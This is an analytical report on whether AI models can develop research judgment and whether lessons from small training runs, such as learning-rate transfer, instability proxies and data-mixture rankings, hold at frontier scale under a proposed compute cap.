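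Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that a model had written what they were reading. They had also spent months on approaches of their own, which might have made them unsympathetic to a different one. Kirgis and colleagues preferred this kind of review to anonymous review because anonymous review is so unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had found nothing.

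A second attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way, except that this agent spent all its money in just over two days. Nobody has reported the same test with Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which did considerably better in TasteVal than either model Kirgis and colleagues used.

Members of Kirgis's core team say they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway fashion. Forecasters from the AI Futures Project, who think such a takeoff could come within years, helped design TasteVal. These views probably affected which tasks each team considered representative of research more than they affected the measurements.

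*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark unrelated to TasteVal, tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Baig and colleagues estimated that an experienced researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Models therefore seem not to share all the preferences these researchers have in common. But nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers' preferences may predict results no better than the majority votes in Wen and colleagues' study.

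### Where the models' answers could have come from

A model can do well on these tests without any unwritten judgment if someone has published the answer. The risk is greatest in Bansal and colleagues' study, because people have discussed Kaggle contests online for years. In one contest, entrants had to predict which requests for a free pizza would succeed. Fable 5.1 proposed adding an input that showed whether the data named the person who gave the pizza. This almost reveals the answer, since a request with a named giver must have succeeded. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96 standard deviations, and the real gain was 2.75. It might have worked out from the column's name that the gain would be large, or read about it.

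Wen and colleagues used publication dates and unpublished ideas to guard against models recalling published results, and TasteVal's developers used new tasks. But the TasteVal Researchers could search the internet throughout, so although the tasks had no published solutions, a model that didn't know a useful technique could look it up. TasteVal therefore measures what a model can do with access to the public literature, which is more than it could do from its weights alone. That makes it a fair test for a pause in which the internet survives, but less informative about a model running on an isolated computer with no library.

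The overall score also mixes the judgment a model starts with and the judgment it acquires during the run. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments in a typical run and saw the result of nearly every one before choosing the next. Supporters of the third view can therefore attribute its high multiplier to learning quickly from experiments, while supporters of the second can attribute it to good instincts it had from the start.

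Outsiders can't check all of this work. Wen and colleagues' paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2025, but most of the others are preprints that haven't been peer reviewed, some only weeks old. TasteVal's tasks have to stay secret to remain useful, so other researchers can't easily look for flaws in them. Bansal and colleagues released their full dataset. Kirgis and colleagues released their reviews but withheld the detailed logs for one of the two projects because the original paper wasn't public yet.

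The models' clearest failures do not fit the first view well. Introductions to experimental work recommend repeating a measurement before believing it and warn against rejecting a hypothesis because of one weak test. Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 were certainly trained on this advice. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the reviewing copy of the model even applied it correctly to the agent's draft, but it listed fatal problems alongside trivial ones, and the agent treated them all alike. The models lacked a sense of which advice mattered most at that moment. Polanyi's medical students had the same gap between knowing the symptoms and making a diagnosis. Practice with real outcomes might close this gap even if more text does not.

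TasteVal tests the first view more directly. Some of its experts had recently worked at frontier laboratories and presumably remembered unpublished lessons from that work. If those lessons gave a large advantage on every kind of training problem, the best expert on each task should have stayed ahead of models trained mostly on public text. By October 2026 the experts had lost that lead, but their lessons from very large runs may have been of little use on a single chip.

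## Whether lessons from small runs hold at frontier scale

During a pause, a model could practise only on small training runs. Any judgment it rebuilt from them would help a team restart frontier training only to the extent that small runs predict large ones. Pretraining the largest K2 model, for example, took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 17,000 times as much as training a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens.

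### Reproducing large-model failures in small models

Engineers first noticed runaway attention scores and drifting output logits in large models, while small models with the same settings trained normally. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) produced both failures in small models by raising the learning rate. The output logits drifted in a model with only 2.4 million parameters when the learning rate was 0.1. The remedies that engineers used on large models also worked on small ones.

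Without normalized queries and keys, a small model trained at a high learning rate fails in the same way as a large model trained at an ordinary rate, because the learning rate at which training fails gets lower as models grow.

To compare models, Wortsman and colleagues trained each one at seven learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3, then calculated

learning-rate sensitivity = average of (final loss − best loss)

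where a failed run counts at its starting loss. Suppose two rates give losses of 3.0 and 3.2, a third run fails, and the starting loss was 10.4. The sensitivity is (0 + 0.2 + 7.4) / 3, or about 2.5. If a remedy brings the third loss down to 3.3, the sensitivity falls to 0.17.

They also forecast a failure. They recorded the largest attention score 2,000 steps into training for models of several sizes, and fitted a curve of that score against model size for each learning rate. Every run with a score above 10,000 had failed. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass 10,000. They trained that model and it failed, with a largest score close to the predicted one.

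An engineer who had never seen a large run fail could also have found the level at which attention scores become harmful. When Wortsman and colleagues forced large ones on a 10-million-parameter model, its loss began to worsen when the scores reached around 1,000. By 10,000, the model did worse than one with no attention or feedforward layers.

Extending trends also exposed a problem that few people had described. AdamW divides each update by the usual size of the gradient plus a tiny constant, normally 10⁻⁸, which prevents division by zero. When gradients are about 10⁻⁶, the constant shrinks updates by only 1%. But gradients get smaller as models grow, and once they reach 10⁻⁸, the constant halves every update. Lowering the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the 4.8-billion-parameter model's loss at a high learning rate.

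Later work supports the method. The 2026 study of drifting logits used the same approach. The Kimi K2 team saw trouble in a 53-billion-parameter model and prepared a remedy, which then worked in a model with about a trillion parameters. This is good evidence that such a lesson can hold at very large scale, although a 53-billion-parameter model is large for a proxy.

Wortsman and colleagues studied runs that slowly diverge, and say they did not study sudden loss spikes, which may be harder to forecast from model size. The K2 Team's 7-billion-parameter model was much less stable than its 32-billion-parameter one, so a curve fitted to the smaller models would have predicted far too many spikes for the larger one.

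### Carrying the learning rate from a small model to a large one

The best-known rule for carrying hyperparameters across model sizes is the maximal update parametrization, or muP. It concerns a model's width, the number of entries in the vectors that pass between its layers.

Each entry that a layer produces is a sum over all the entries it receives. AdamW moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the width, and these movements tend to push the sum in the same direction. If the width doubles, the sum therefore changes about twice as much per step. To cancel this, muP lowers the learning rate for most of the weights:

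learning rate at the new width = learning rate at the old width × (old width / new width)

If 0.01 works best at a width of 256, the rule gives 0.000625 at a width of 4,096.

According to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), the researchers who introduced this method tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its settings for a 6.7-billion-parameter one. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the large model's pretraining. The researchers didn't guarantee that the method would work when the batch size, architecture or training length changed.

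Training length matters a great deal because a frontier run is much longer than its proxies, as well as much wider. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), which tested sparse models (models that use only some of their parameters for each token), the best learning rate carried over well between widths but fell as training increased from 5,000 steps to 20,000.

Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared muP with a simpler approach. They trained sparse models with between 550 million and 3 billion parameters at seven learning rates, found the best rate for each size and amount of data, and fitted a formula:

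best learning rate ∝ N^−0.22 × D^−0.35

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Ten times as many parameters lowers the best rate by 40%, and ten times as much data lowers it by 55%.

They then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, once with the formula's rate and once with the rate that muP gave from a 2-billion-parameter proxy. At both sizes, the models trained with the formula's rate did better on tests of knowledge in English and Chinese, even though the muP rules included newer corrections for weight decay and training length.

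This result is evidence against muP, but it supports extrapolating from small runs, since the formula also came from small runs. The test was still far from frontier scale. Training the larger model, which used 1.3 billion parameters per token, took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a five-hundredth of the K2 figure. The formula's learning rate also may not have been the best one available, even though it beat muP's.

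Researchers disagree about why muP works when it does. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found that muP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay keeps the updates in proportion across models of different widths. They think muP mostly acts like a longer warm-up, the early period when engineers gradually raise the learning rate.

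*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) also reports that muP works well even though its assumptions fail. It stresses the learning rate of the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. But when Zhou and colleagues tuned that layer separately, they saw no significant improvement.

A model that learned muP from papers published before 2025 might therefore give good advice but explain it incorrectly. That would do little harm while new runs resembled past ones. But if a new run differed, an engineer who asked the model whether the advice still applied could get a confident explanation that later experiments had contradicted.

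### Whether data mixtures keep their order

The Olmix and RegMix results suggest that lessons about data mixtures from small runs hold up to a few billion parameters. But the K2 Team forecast a reversal at 32 billion, and Microsoft AI has seen rankings change with scale.

Rankings can change with scale because some mixtures gain more from extra computing. Suppose mixture A starts with a loss of 3.00 and mixture B with 3.10, and each tenfold increase in computing lowers A's loss by 5% and B's by 7%. After one increase, A still leads with a loss of 2.85 to B's 2.88. After a second, B leads with 2.68 to A's 2.71. A team would have to test both mixtures at several sizes to see that B is improving faster. If it tested only at the starting size, it would choose A.

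Repetition can also change the order. If a team has 5 billion tokens of excellent mathematics text and makes it 10% of the mixture, a proxy run on 20 billion tokens uses less than half of the text. A run on a trillion tokens needs 100 billion tokens of it, so it goes through the text 20 times. The proxy would therefore overstate the source's value in the large run. An engineer who anticipates this can give the proxy only 100 million tokens of the text, so that it also goes through them 20 times.

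Choosing the wrong data mixture may not waste much compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. But those runs used between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP. To check whether mixtures rank the same way at frontier scale, a developer would have to train several frontier models, and no developer seems to have published such a test.

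### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues provide the main evidence against relying on small runs. They measured how much computing a new method saves. A method that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the computing has a gain of 10.

One study compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level, which takes more computing for either design. Extending the trend to about 10²² FLOP, a typical computing budget for 2023, gives a 352-fold gain for an early version of the transformer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated the transformer's gain at only about 7-fold.

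The figure of 352 depends on extending a curve from tiny models over several orders of magnitude. The researchers also say better settings for the LSTM could shrink the gap. Even so, the small runs favoured the transformer by a wide margin. An engineer who saw only those runs would have underestimated the gain but still correctly chosen the transformer.

The more worrying case is a method that makes small models worse but large ones better, because a team restricted to small runs would discard it. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility but don't give an example.

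Their other results mostly support relying on small runs. They combined several improvements made since 2017, including better normalization and a better way of encoding token order, and the gain hardly changed with size. But the changes overlapped, so combining them with the move from LSTM to transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. A team that tests each change separately will overestimate the combined gain at any scale.

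The clearest case of a wrong conclusion drawn from small runs is about how to divide a computing budget. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded from fairly small models that developers should put most of any budget increase into bigger models and comparatively little into more data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow equally. Other researchers traced the difference to the small size of the 2020 models, a parameter count that left out the embedding layer, and a fixed-length warm-up period.

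The two rules are about equally efficient in the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, so their runs gave little sign of the mistake. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that following the 2020 rule at 2023 scale would have taken 3.7 times as much computing to reach the same result. An engineer today can read the correction, but a team that made a new mistake of this kind during a pause might not find out until it restarted.

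AI companies' budgets suggest that they don't trust small runs alone. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that most of their spending on computing goes to experiments, and that checking whether a method scales often takes a lot of compute. The spending on experiments also includes many small runs, so it doesn't show how much the companies spend on testing at large scale.

### Problems that small runs rarely show

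Some problems come from the number of chips. Suppose each chip fails once every five years on average. A cluster of 16 chips would have a failure about every four months, and a cluster of 10,000 about every four hours. Such failures caused many of OPT-175B's restarts, but a model that had practised on 16 chips would have seen very few chip failures.

A team can rehearse some of this by switching off chips on purpose, but it can't easily rehearse faults that appear only when thousands of chips exchange results at every step. During a pause, companies would keep running large data centres for existing models, which would preserve some of the relevant skills, but answering users' questions generally requires far fewer chips to work in step.

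Methods for dividing a training run among chips are also hard to develop on a small cluster. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models and found that 9 needed almost no total computing to develop. One of these was ZeRO, which spreads the data training keeps in memory across many chips, but its developers used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

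Small models may also lack the ability an engineer wants to improve. If two data mixtures both produce small models that score 25% on a four-choice test, the same as guessing, the test can't show which mixture is better for a large model. Engineers can instead measure the loss on test material, as Microsoft AI did, but they then have to assume that a lower loss in a small model means more correct answers in a large one.

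### How much practice a compute cap would allow

By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes

6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

A training run of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP is 1.2% of the size at which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes to begin monitoring, which is 10²² FLOP. Even training a model with 9 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens would stay just below that threshold.

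A limit on each run doesn't limit the number of runs, which depends on how many chips a team has. The draft rates an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second. If training achieves 40% of that, the number of billion-parameter runs is:

| Hardware | Time per run | Runs per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | 3.5 days | about 100 |
| 16 H100s | 5.3 hours | about 1,700 |
| 10,000 H100s, running separate experiments | 3.5 days each | about 1 million |

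All of these runs are equally far below the threshold. A cap on total hardware would restrict practice much more. Repeating the 2,653 experiments that Wang and colleagues collected would take nearly 20 years on one H100 and about 15 months on 16.

The draft limits hardware only outside monitored facilities, where no cluster may exceed 16 H100s or their equivalent, and owners may not network clusters to work together. These rules seriously hinder a single large run, but researchers can still run small experiments separately and compare the results.

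Two other provisions could matter more. The draft counts large-scale hyperparameter searches as training runs, so inspectors might add up all the runs in one search. In that case, 84 runs of billion-parameter models would cross the monitoring threshold. Negotiators would have to decide where one search ends and another begins. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, however little computing it used.

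Governments could instead give each developer a computing budget. Barnett's example is 10²¹ FLOP a month, enough for eight training runs of a one-billion-parameter model. He also estimates that about half of the 36 innovations would have been possible on 8 H100s. He counts only the experiments in the paper that introduced each method, leaving out failed attempts and most later tests at larger scale.

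The draft is strictest about those later tests. Runs large enough for monitoring may use only techniques on an approved list. A team could discover a new optimizer in small runs but couldn't try it in a monitored run until the authorities approved it. Without that approval, the largest test of the optimizer would be about a 200th the size of the K2 run. Under the draft, researchers could therefore still form many opinions about training, but they would have much less opportunity to test whether those opinions hold at scale.

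### A model's judgment at frontier scale

No public study appears to have used a model's judgment, formed on small runs, to steer a frontier-scale run. The tests of judgment described earlier were all much smaller. An attempt in *TasteVal*, 40 hours on one H100, could use at most 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about as much as a single training run of a billion-parameter model. The ordinary language models that Wang and colleagues pretrained had between 100 million and 190 million parameters.

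In one of their comparisons, Claude Opus 5 predicted the effects of changes to a 190-million-parameter model, with and without records from other set-ups that included a 100-million-parameter model of the same family. The records improved its ranking of the changes, from a correlation of 0.72 to 0.78, but its average error in predicting the size of the effects rose slightly, from 0.0079 to 0.0086 bits per byte. This could be a problem for a frontier run, where the size of an effect can matter as much as the ranking, because a small benefit may not justify the risk of an untested change.

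Forecasts of AI progress can depend heavily on whether such results carry over. TasteVal substitutes its trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, which moves the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. The paper calls the substitution naive and says the 2028 date holds only if the skill it measured reflects skill in frontier research.

A team restarting after a pause could work up to a frontier run in stages. It could train models with a ten-thousandth, a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the final run's compute, and have its stored model predict each result in advance. Together, those four runs would use about 11% as much compute as the final one. If the predictions began to fail at a hundredth, the team would find out after using about 1% of the final run's compute. The smaller runs wouldn't reveal a failure that occurs only at full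 size, so the team would discover it during the most expensive run.
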